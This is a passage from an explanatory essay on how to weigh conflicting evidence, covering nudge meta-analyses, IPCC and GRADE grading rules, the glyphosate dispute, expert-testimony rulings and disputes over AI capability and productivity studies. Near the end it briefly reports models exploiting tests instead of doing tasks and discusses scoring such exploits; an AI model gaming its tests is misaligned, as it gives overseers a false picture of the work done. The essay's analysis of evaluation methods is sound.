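Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* that good practice would not pool such different nudges, and said they had done so, as Mertens and colleagues had, to test that team's conclusion. But they defended using the average as a guide to individual studies. Few people would prefer a restaurant with five stars from two ratings to one with 4.7 stars from 200, because two perfect ratings could easily be luck. By the same reasoning, a policymaker shouldn't expect bedtime reminders to have an effect of 1.18 just because a study of 20 teenagers found one. Using the average and spread of the effects of similar nudges, Maier and colleagues reduced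 that estimate to 0.07.

Data Colada replied that their critics had confused a meaningless average with the average of something that varies a lot. Imagine three structures that are two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high. Their average height is "2", with no variation, but it means nothing because the units differ. Taylor Swift's relatives vary in height, but their average height in inches is meaningful.

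Expressing every effect in standard deviations, as the meta-analysis did, isn't enough to make the effects comparable, because their size can still depend heavily on what the researchers recorded. In the pasta study, according to Replication Index, many customers finished the dish and so received the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 instead of 3.08.

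Data Colada is right that nobody should predict a particular nudge's effect from the overall average, and Maier and colleagues are right that reading studies one at a time makes lucky results look too good. Their correction of the bedtime study is reasonable if other reminders are a fair guide to bedtime reminders, and someone has to judge whether they are before calculating the correction.

### Too many choices?

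The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that judgments like this undermine meta-analysis in general. In *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011), he says that a method of combining evidence should limit how far people can disagree about a hypothesis after using it (*constraint*) and should not be sensitive to the analyst's personal biases (*objectivity*). He argues that meta-analysis often meets neither condition, because analysts must choose which studies to include, how to measure the effect, how to score each study's quality and how to average the results.

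In several cases, analysts have reached opposite conclusions. Two meta-analyses in the same issue of a medical journal disagreed about whether a common class of antidepressants is associated with suicide attempts. Employees of private consulting companies wrote two meta-analyses that found no link between formaldehyde and leukaemia, while researchers at academic and government institutions wrote two that found a raised risk. In a study of 106 reviews of second-hand smoke, the odds of concluding that it was harmless were 88 times as high for reviewers with tobacco industry funding as for those without it.

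Holman's *In defense of meta-analysis* replies that most such criticisms overlook the full range of procedures available to meta-analysts, and that the rest apply just as much to other ways of judging evidence. In his view, a method lacks constraint only if people who apply it properly get very different results, so a mistake such as miscalculating an effect doesn't count against the method. He examines two conflicting reviews of antidepressants and finds inconsistent coding in the data, with "moderately improved" patients counted as responding to treatment in one study but not in another. Readers can discover this by comparing the review with the original articles, but they usually have a much harder time checking how an expert weighed the evidence informally.

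The nudge dispute supports both Stegenga and Holman to some extent. Analysts used the same data to support averages from −0.01 to 0.43, as Stegenga would expect. But almost all of that range depends on whether they corrected for severe bias. Those who did agreed fairly closely, with averages from −0.01 to 0.11. If ignoring severe bias is a mistake rather than a legitimate option, Holman's test is nearly met. The minimum wage literature is a harder case for Holman, because the two sides still disagree about whether a correction is appropriate.

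Stegenga prefers the older approach of the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who drew on many kinds of reasoning and evidence. That evidence can include laboratory and animal studies that meta-analysts usually leave out, so the approach comes closer to meeting the requirement of total evidence. However, it leaves even more choices to the analyst. Holman points to the drug DES, which doctors widely prescribed between 1950 and 1970 to prevent miscarriage. He says reliance on meta-analysis would have stopped its use after 1954.

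### One large study against many small ones

Suppose the five published studies from the start of this section, which average 0.23, are followed by a large preregistered study that estimates the effect at 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The ordinary weighted average of all six is 0.09, still more than three standard errors from zero. A random-effects model gives 0.18, because the large study gets only a quarter of the weight. Both averages are too high, since the treatment has no effect and adding an unbiased study to a biased set reduces the bias without removing it.

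The reader instead needs to compare the chance that selective reporting would have made the small studies agree even if there were no effect with the chance that the large study would have found nothing even if the effect were real. As with shared flaws, these chances limit how much either side's evidence can count, however many studies or participants it has. If the reader began undecided and puts the first chance at 30% and the second at 5%, the odds are roughly 6 to 1 against the effect. If the small studies were all preregistered and every result was published, the first might be only 1%, and the odds would be about 5 to 1 in favour.

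Selective reporting is a likely explanation for agreement among small studies if they had no preregistered plans, if most of their results are barely significant, or if the larger ones among them found smaller effects. A count of the studies that researchers registered but never published is even better evidence.

A large sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen method. If 35 laboratories use the same unsuitable materials, they will all miss the effect. The large study deserves more weight if its researchers followed their plan, checked that the treatment worked as intended in each place, and got an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter. In the example, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which excludes the published effect of 0.23 but not an effect of 0.05. If 0.05 would matter in practice, the large study has refuted the size of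 the published effect but not its existence.

When these conditions hold, a reader can side with the large study without finding a mistake in each small one. All five small studies could have been carefully designed and honestly analysed, because the bias came from which studies were published.

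## How assessment bodies grade disputed evidence

Some organisations have to give governments, doctors or judges a verdict on disputed evidence and defend it to people who wanted a different one. Many have written rules for this, which usually combine weighing the evidence with a limited duty to answer objections.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. Its authors judge published work and state how certain each main finding is. They still use the method that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors first rate a finding on two scales:

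- Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency.
- Agreement is low, medium or high.

Authors can then combine their ratings of evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both, but there is no fixed conversion, so two teams may give the same pair of ratings different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those ratings without a confidence level.

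Authors who can estimate a probability may add a likelihood term. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors should give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Confidence is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a crude model that puts the chance of a flood at 95%. For the same reason, authors shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

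A contrary result makes the evidence less consistent and may also lower agreement, so it can count against a finding on both scales. Authors don't have to rebut it, but they must give a *traceable account* in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. If an effect could be either positive or negative, they should describe the evidence or the conditions for each. The panel therefore requires authors to weigh contrary results and show how they weighed them, which is close to the disclosure form of the rebuttal requirement.

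Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before the discussion starts.

### How the authors read the scales

In a 2018 survey reported in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), more than 200 IPCC authors assigned confidence levels to paired ratings of evidence and agreement. They gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. When evidence was robust, 3% declined to assign a level if agreement was high, compared with 14% if agreement was low.

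That second pair is puzzling, because robust evidence is supposed to be consistent. It could describe a question with many good studies that experts read differently, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. From a single confidence level, readers could not tell that question from one that hardly anyone has studied.

The authors also translated likelihood terms into ranges of probability. For "likely", 50% of their ranges fell inside the official range when confidence was high, but only 18% did when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. This test is rather strict, since a range of 60% to 90% for "likely" would fail. But the errors were systematic, with medium confidence pulling the authors' estimates towards 50%.

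That is a mistake under the panel's rules, but it is a sensible way to think, since anyone who doubts the model behind a 90% estimate should usually choose a less extreme probability. The authors seem to have merged two judgments that the rules keep separate.

The panel's special reports of 2018 and 2019 show the same confusion. Twelve authors and two members of the panel's leadership gave interviews about the 2019 reports, and most treated confidence as a formula applied to evidence and agreement. Two thought a confidence level adds something because the authors put their own names behind the finding. Some authors added the uncertainty terms after writing their sections.

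Policymakers mostly read the short summaries, which include little of the disagreement. The 2018 summary contained no ratings of evidence and agreement, and in the two 2019 summaries they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the uncertainty terms. Findings with low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Space is short, and governments, which approve each line, may ask why they are being told something the authors have little confidence in. That's a fair question, but omitting these findings means that the panel discloses much of the contrary evidence only in the chapters.

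### Two hundred thousand comments

The IPCC does require authors to answer comments on their drafts. An IPCC background paper for a meeting in Reading, *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), explains that authors must respond to every outside comment from the first formal draft onwards, either accepting it or stating why they don't. The panel publishes all the comments and responses.

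According to slides for the same meeting, IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026), 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 papers for the first of the previous assessment's three main volumes. They received more than 78,000 comments, or about 333 per author. The three volumes together drew about 200,000 comments.

A contrary study can go unanswered unless a reviewer raises it. If one does, the authors must explain publicly why they accept or reject the point. This works because there is a deadline and the authors don't have to persuade the reviewer. The duty is still much stronger than the one most journals impose. Its weakness is that authors judge objections to their own text, although separate review editors check that the authors have considered each comment.

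The climate literature is now too large for the panel's authors to read in full, so they may fail to comment on a study because they haven't found it. According to the background paper, which the panel has not endorsed, the number of new climate studies each year is comparable to all the literature in the panel's first four assessments. Climate modellers run organised comparisons of their models, but reviewers of other climate evidence mostly write traditional literature reviews, often without a fixed search method or a check on the quality of each study. The paper recommends more use of systematic reviews, in which researchers set out in advance how they will find, select and appraise studies.

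Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. The group includes Mastrandrea, who was first author on the 2010 guidance. They argue that confidence statements often come from expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat, and they propose basing statements about the effects of climate policies on systematic reviews. Such reviews would make contrary studies harder to overlook. They would still require judgment, as the dispute over nudges showed, but readers could see where it was used.

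### GRADE and the price of an unexplained conflict

Medicine already has such a system, GRADE, which the background paper calls complementary to the climate panel's guidance. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness (the studies don't quite match the question), imprecision and publication bias.

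Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) explain the second problem in *Core GRADE 3*. They define inconsistency as *unexplained* variability between results, so a conflict that someone can explain doesn't count. Reviewers go through these steps:

1. Before looking at the results, they write down a few hypotheses, ideally no more than three, about what might change the effect and in which direction.
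2. They check whether the studies' estimates differ importantly and their confidence intervals overlap little. If not, they leave the rating alone.
3. They compare the estimates with a threshold, which is either no effect or the smallest effect that would matter to patients. If most estimates are on the same side, they leave the rating alone.
4. If a substantial proportion are on each side, they test their hypotheses. If one gives a credible explanation, they report the groups separately and judge the consistency of each. Otherwise they lower the rating.

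Under GRADE, reviewers weigh a contrary result but don't have to rebut it. A serious conflict lowers their certainty in the finding until someone explains it. This seems a good compromise, because it gives researchers a reason to look for an explanation without making doctors wait for one before treating patients.

Reviewers state their hypotheses first for the same reason as in moderator analysis. One group of reviewers compared early and delayed HIV treatment in patients who also had tuberculosis. Earlier research had found more harmful immune reactions in patients with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, which suggested that early treatment would do worse in those patients. The results pointed the other way, though not significantly (*p* = 0.12). Without the earlier prediction, someone might have presented that pattern as a discovery.

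The third step is less convincing because it comes close to vote counting. In the earlier example, four studies estimated an effect at 0.30 and a fifth estimated it at −0.10. The fifth study's interval doesn't overlap the others, but a reviewer who followed the steps literally would not lower the rating for inconsistency, because four of the five estimates are above zero. The reviewer might still lower it for imprecision, since the adjusted interval for the average just included zero.

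When there is only one study, no other results can conflict with it, so its certainty rating is never lowered for inconsistency. A second trial with the opposite result could therefore lower the rating, even though it adds evidence. Reviewers should remember this when comparing a rating based on one trial with a rating based on several.

People also misapply the system. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* lists common problems, including over-reliance on the *I²* statistic and treating each judgment as yes-or-no when it is a matter of degree.

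### Why the agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Official bodies that assess the same question sometimes contradict each other. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The European Chemicals Agency later decided against classifying it as a carcinogen, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

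IARC and the regulators relied partly on different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies, while regulators also use unpublished ones that manufacturers submit. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the studies of genetic damage that IARC and the EPA had listed. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned, 1% of which found damage, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found damage. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, but his choices in making the comparison can't easily explain a gap that large.

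The bodies also weighed evidence differently. All of them thought the link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people was weak or unproven, so their conclusions depended heavily on experiments with rats and mice. IARC gave weight to tests of whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA put more emphasis on direct comparisons between dosed and undosed animals, and on how often such tumours had appeared in untreated animals in earlier experiments.

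In assessing glyphosate, IARC put considerable weight on tests of the weedkillers that farmers spray, which contain other ingredients, whereas the regulators concentrated on glyphosate itself. Both could be right if the other ingredients do some of the damage. This difference matters more than the one usually used to explain their disagreement, which is that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all (a *hazard*), while regulators often ask how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive (a *risk*). The European Chemicals Agency also classifies hazards and still disagreed with IARC.

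IARC's working groups weigh contrary studies and describe them in their reports, but they don't have to refute them. EFSA had to do more when it assessed glyphosate, because the European Commission asked it to consider IARC's findings, and it publicly explained why it disagreed. In 2022, a US federal appeals court set aside the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The EPA had also said that it could not determine whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and the court found that it had not adequately explained how both statements could hold.

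### "Weight of scientific evidence" in American rules

American laws often require agencies to weigh evidence without specifying how. Since 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required the EPA to base many decisions about industrial chemicals on "the weight of the scientific evidence". In a 2017 rule, the EPA interpreted this as a systematic review with a protocol set in advance. Staff evaluate each study's strengths and limitations before combining the studies.

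President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on May 23, 2025, applied a similar idea across the federal government. Agency staff must weigh each relevant piece of information by its quality and relevance, then combine it openly with the rest before reaching a judgment. The order lists nine features of good science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and acceptance of negative results, and directs agencies to provide for considering dissenting views.

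As written, the order requires weighing the evidence as a whole, with a duty of disclosure, and no contrary result can block a finding by itself. Thousands of scientists nevertheless signed an open letter against it. They objected mainly to its enforcement, which lets political appointees correct scientific information and discipline staff who break the rules. Critics also feared that officials would use the demand for reproducibility to dismiss studies that are hard to repeat, such as those that follow people for decades or rely on confidential medical records.

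Those fears are reasonable, even though most researchers would endorse the nine features. If the person who judges which studies are credible answers to a politician who wants a particular result, that person can give a contrary study too much or too little weight while appearing to follow the order.

### One study at a time, or all of them together

Before a jury hears a scientific expert, an American federal judge must decide, yes or no, whether the testimony is reliable enough.

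In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer on PCBs that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. His experts cited experiments on infant mice and four studies of workers, and the Supreme Court examined each of the four. The first reported lung cancer deaths, but its researchers were unwilling to attribute them to PCBs. The second found an increase that was not statistically significant. The third concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the workers in the fourth had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Court held that the trial judge could exclude the testimony because the gap between the data and the experts' opinion was too great. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, answered that weighing all the available evidence is not unscientific, and that the EPA does it when it assesses risks.

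A federal appeals court took something like his view in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had a rare leukaemia and blamed benzene. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, admitted that no single line of evidence proved the link, but argued that several together supported it. The trial judge examined the lines separately, found each one inadequate and excluded Smith's testimony. The appeals court reversed the exclusion because Smith's conclusion had not depended on any one line.

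The arithmetic supports *Milward*. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 against a chemical causing a disease, and three independent lines of evidence are each three times as probable if it does as if it doesn't. Each line alone raises the probability from 9% to only 23%, so a judge who considers them separately will reject all three. Together they raise it to 73%. This holds only if the lines are independent and each bears on the question. A study of mineral oil that doesn't mention PCBs has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for a claim about PCBs, so adding more like it doesn't help. The Supreme Court was therefore right to look at each study in *Joiner*. A judge can assess how much each study contributes without requiring any of them to prove the case alone.

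To win, Milward also had to show that benzene had caused his own illness. He relied on a second expert, who cited studies linking his level of exposure to a higher risk but would not explain why she preferred them to studies that conflicted with them. In 2016 the same appeals court upheld a decision to exclude her testimony, and Milward lost. An expert in that court may rely on the evidence as a whole, but has to be willing to discuss the part that disagrees.

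## What a contrary result shows about an AI system

Expert witnesses in a case like *Milward* all claim that one thing causes another. Published claims about AI systems take several logical forms, and a result that refutes a claim of one form can be almost no evidence against a claim of another.

| Form of claim | Example | Effect of a contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | No current model can solve this puzzle | One verified success refutes it |
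| Ability | This model can solve the puzzle | A failure counts weakly against it |
| Average or tendency | Programmers finish sooner with AI | It shifts the estimate, so readers have to weigh it |
| Ranking | Model A is better at programming than model B | Readers have to weigh it with the other comparisons |

When an AI system fails a test, the failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to bring the ability out. This effort, which includes the choice of prompts, tools and budget, is called *elicitation*. Suppose an evaluator's set-up would reveal an ability 60% of the time if the model had it. A model with the ability would then fail 40% of the time, and a model without it would always fail, so a reader who started at 50% should still give the ability a 29% chance after seeing a failure. A second evaluator who gets the same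 result with the same prompts and budget adds little evidence, because both tests could have missed the ability for the same reason.

Both kinds of claim also need to state the test conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should specify, including the exact version of the system, its settings, the tools it may use and its inference budget, such as a limit on how much text it may produce. Without these details, two people can disagree about whether a model can do something because they have different tests in mind.

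### Apple's puzzles

That happened in June 2025, after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

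The team gave each model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, about eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. More surprisingly, the models wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit, and giving them the algorithm for the solution didn't help.

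Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers", but acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He called the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach artificial general intelligence "truly remote", though he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks.

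So the same experiment supported both a narrow claim, that certain models couldn't write out long solutions without tools, and some very broad claims about what language models can ever do. The replies weakened the broad claims much more than the narrow one.

### Impossible crossings and missing tokens

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest point concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger versions. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so they had marked models as failing on puzzles that could not be solved.

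This invalidates the River Crossing results for six or more pairs but doesn't affect the results for fewer pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on solvable versions with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty because a four-seat boat leaves many ways to succeed even with 100 pairs, while a three-seat boat leaves very few with five. The claim that reasoning models can't manage large crossings was therefore wrong, but the models did have trouble when there were very few ways to succeed.

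Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi failures came from limits on output. Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten, so a budget of 64,000 tokens would be enough for 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this in a revised version and argued instead that models choose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

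Later tests count against this as the main explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and no answer was cut short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the need for a long answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

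As a last argument, Lawsen ran an experiment, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high. Lawsen admitted running too few trials for good statistics, which would matter for a claim about how often models succeed. But a single working program is enough to refute the claim that a model can't produce a solution for 15 disks. It doesn't refute the claim that the model can't write out all 32,767 moves itself. The result is also weak evidence of general reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen many times in training.

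### Small errors in a long list

A sudden collapse looks like the point at which a model stops understanding the puzzle. But it can also happen if the model makes rare random mistakes at a constant rate. If each move is correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting a list of *T* moves entirely right is *pᵀ*. With *p* at 99.8%, the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
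|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varying how many moves they had to give. The disks had randomly shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the accuracy curve fitted a mathematical model in which small errors build up. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

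The explanation is probably right about much of the Tower of Hanoi result, but it doesn't explain why models wrote out less reasoning on the harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Whatever the reason, a model that makes one mistake in 500 moves is still unsuitable for a job that needs 1,000 correct moves in a row.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The stronger models generally solved larger puzzles, but they too failed as the puzzles grew. The team took abrupt failure as a sign that models rely on shortcuts instead of real reasoning. That inference is weak, because a constant error rate can also produce abrupt failure. Under the formula in their own paper, a model that gets each step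 right with probability *p* gets all *T* steps right with probability *pᵀ*, which can drop sharply as *T* grows. They also define the collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point. Their results are better evidence that newer models still fail on large puzzles than of why they fail.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 another team solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this by giving each move to a separate call to a language model. Their system, MAKER, sampled answers for each move until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, and threw away responses with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting.

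If each vote is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are virtually impossible. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. This works only if errors in the votes are independent. An error that the model makes every time would win the vote, so the team tried to discard responses that might share an error.

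MAKER refutes the claim that systems built from language models can't carry out very long tasks without errors. It doesn't refute Apple's claim about a single model writing out a whole solution. It also doesn't show that models can plan such a task, because Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what each step would be.

Tools make as much difference as voting. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model had to find the next term using the terms already found and 32 new examples. A guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. As the list of known terms grew, each step took more calculation, but the model always had enough information to find the answer.

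With 15 known terms and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 6 out of 10. With 127 known terms, each got 3 out of 100. When Koplow and colleagues let the models write and run code, Sol got 50 out of 50 and Opus 49 out of 50. With 255 known terms, the models were close to guessing without tools and still nearly perfect with them.

There is good evidence both that these models can't do this without tools and that they can do it with tools, and these findings don't contradict each other. Apple's narrow finding has therefore held up fairly well, even for models released a year later, but the broad claims have not. People who use these systems for real work normally let them run code, so the systems' scores without it are a poor guide to what they can do in practice.

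A much more dramatic success could count against the broadest claim, that language models can't reason beyond what they have seen. Koplow and colleagues mention OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to do this. But someone has to verify a success before it can refute a claim of inability, and a mathematical proof takes much longer to check than a list of disk moves.

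### Do programmers work faster with AI?

One example can't refute an average. Carro and colleagues classify studies of human users separately from capability evaluations because the user studies treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on people.

The most surprising such study is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Beforehand they had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

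METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), gave estimates in the opposite direction. Programmers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

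For the returning programmers, the old and new estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart if we treat them as independent. AI tools had improved between the two studies, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict. METR also warned that its new figures were unreliable, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true saving was larger. The follow-up is a good reason not to quote the 19% as a fact about programmers today, but it doesn't show that the first trial was wrong about early 2025.

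Other studies measured different outcomes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. Adopters produced code faster for a while, but their code stayed more complex and kept drawing more automated warnings about its quality. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

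These results can all be true. METR timed individual tasks, He and colleagues tracked the output and quality of whole projects, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work through to software that people could use. If activity rises by 180% and releases by 30%, each release involves about twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity may be useful work that users don't notice, and some may be code that nobody needed. Averaging the 19% slowdown with the 180% increase would be meaningless, because the first measures time per task and the second measures how much activity there was.

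### Nine successes among 153 novices

People have also read too much into a trial that found no significant effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of biology tasks with or without help from AI models. The main outcome was completing a core set of tasks, which four people (5.2%) did with AI and five (6.6%) did without it.

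With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. The team also pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is almost equally probable whether AI doubles the success rate or has no effect, so it gives little reason to favor either possibility over the other.

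The trial is even weaker evidence about more recent claims. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models with people who had little experience. Novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, so the trial may have missed abilities that an expert would bring out. But experts also need less help, so AI may not help them more.

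The result therefore doesn't rebut Anthropic's claim, nor does the 1.4 figure support it. The claim needs evidence from models like the ones it covers and users of similar skill. The trial does make a very large benefit for novices using those older models less likely.

### When the test itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real faults in open-source software to fix and checks each fix by running tests. AI companies used the benchmark for years to show that their models were getting better at programming. OpenAI released this version in 2024, and on February 23, 2026 it published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

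The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, which is known as *contamination*.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better. A model that fixed all 500 faults correctly could fail the 82 problems with faulty tests and score only 83.6%. A model that remembered the original programmers' fixes could pass those problems too and score higher without being better at fixing faults.

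The audit is an undercutting defeater, so it weakens the evidence that models are good at programming without showing that they are bad at it. Running the same benchmark again wouldn't restore that evidence. A model's supporters need results on problems the model can't have seen, with tests that accept any correct fix.

Contamination also makes agreement between results weaker evidence. If five companies report progress on the same benchmark, leaked answers may explain all five results, so together they may count for little more than one. Different benchmarks help only if their answers didn't leak in the same way, which is hard to guarantee because models from different companies train on much of the same public text.

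Even a clean benchmark stops being useful when every leading model does well on it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separated the best models. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A one-point lead in a ranking is therefore often due to chance. In their own survey, Ulurmak and Kurban asked whether several studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which differences in method might explain a disagreement, rather than counting the studies on each side.

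### One model, several scores

Evaluators can also reach different scores for one model without anyone making a mistake. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's attempts, and it didn't regard the figures as robust.

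A model sometimes gets the required result by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, so its success rate depends on how the evaluator scores those exploits. METR has reported such cases, as Ulurmak and Kurban note. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model does the task 50 times, exploits the test 20 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts the exploits as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if they are left out. The 50% figure is the best guide to whether the model will do the work as asked, but 62.5% may be a fairer estimate of its ability if it could have done some of those 20 tasks without exploiting the test. Anyone who cites only one of these figures should say which scoring rule produced it.

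The software around a model also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model.

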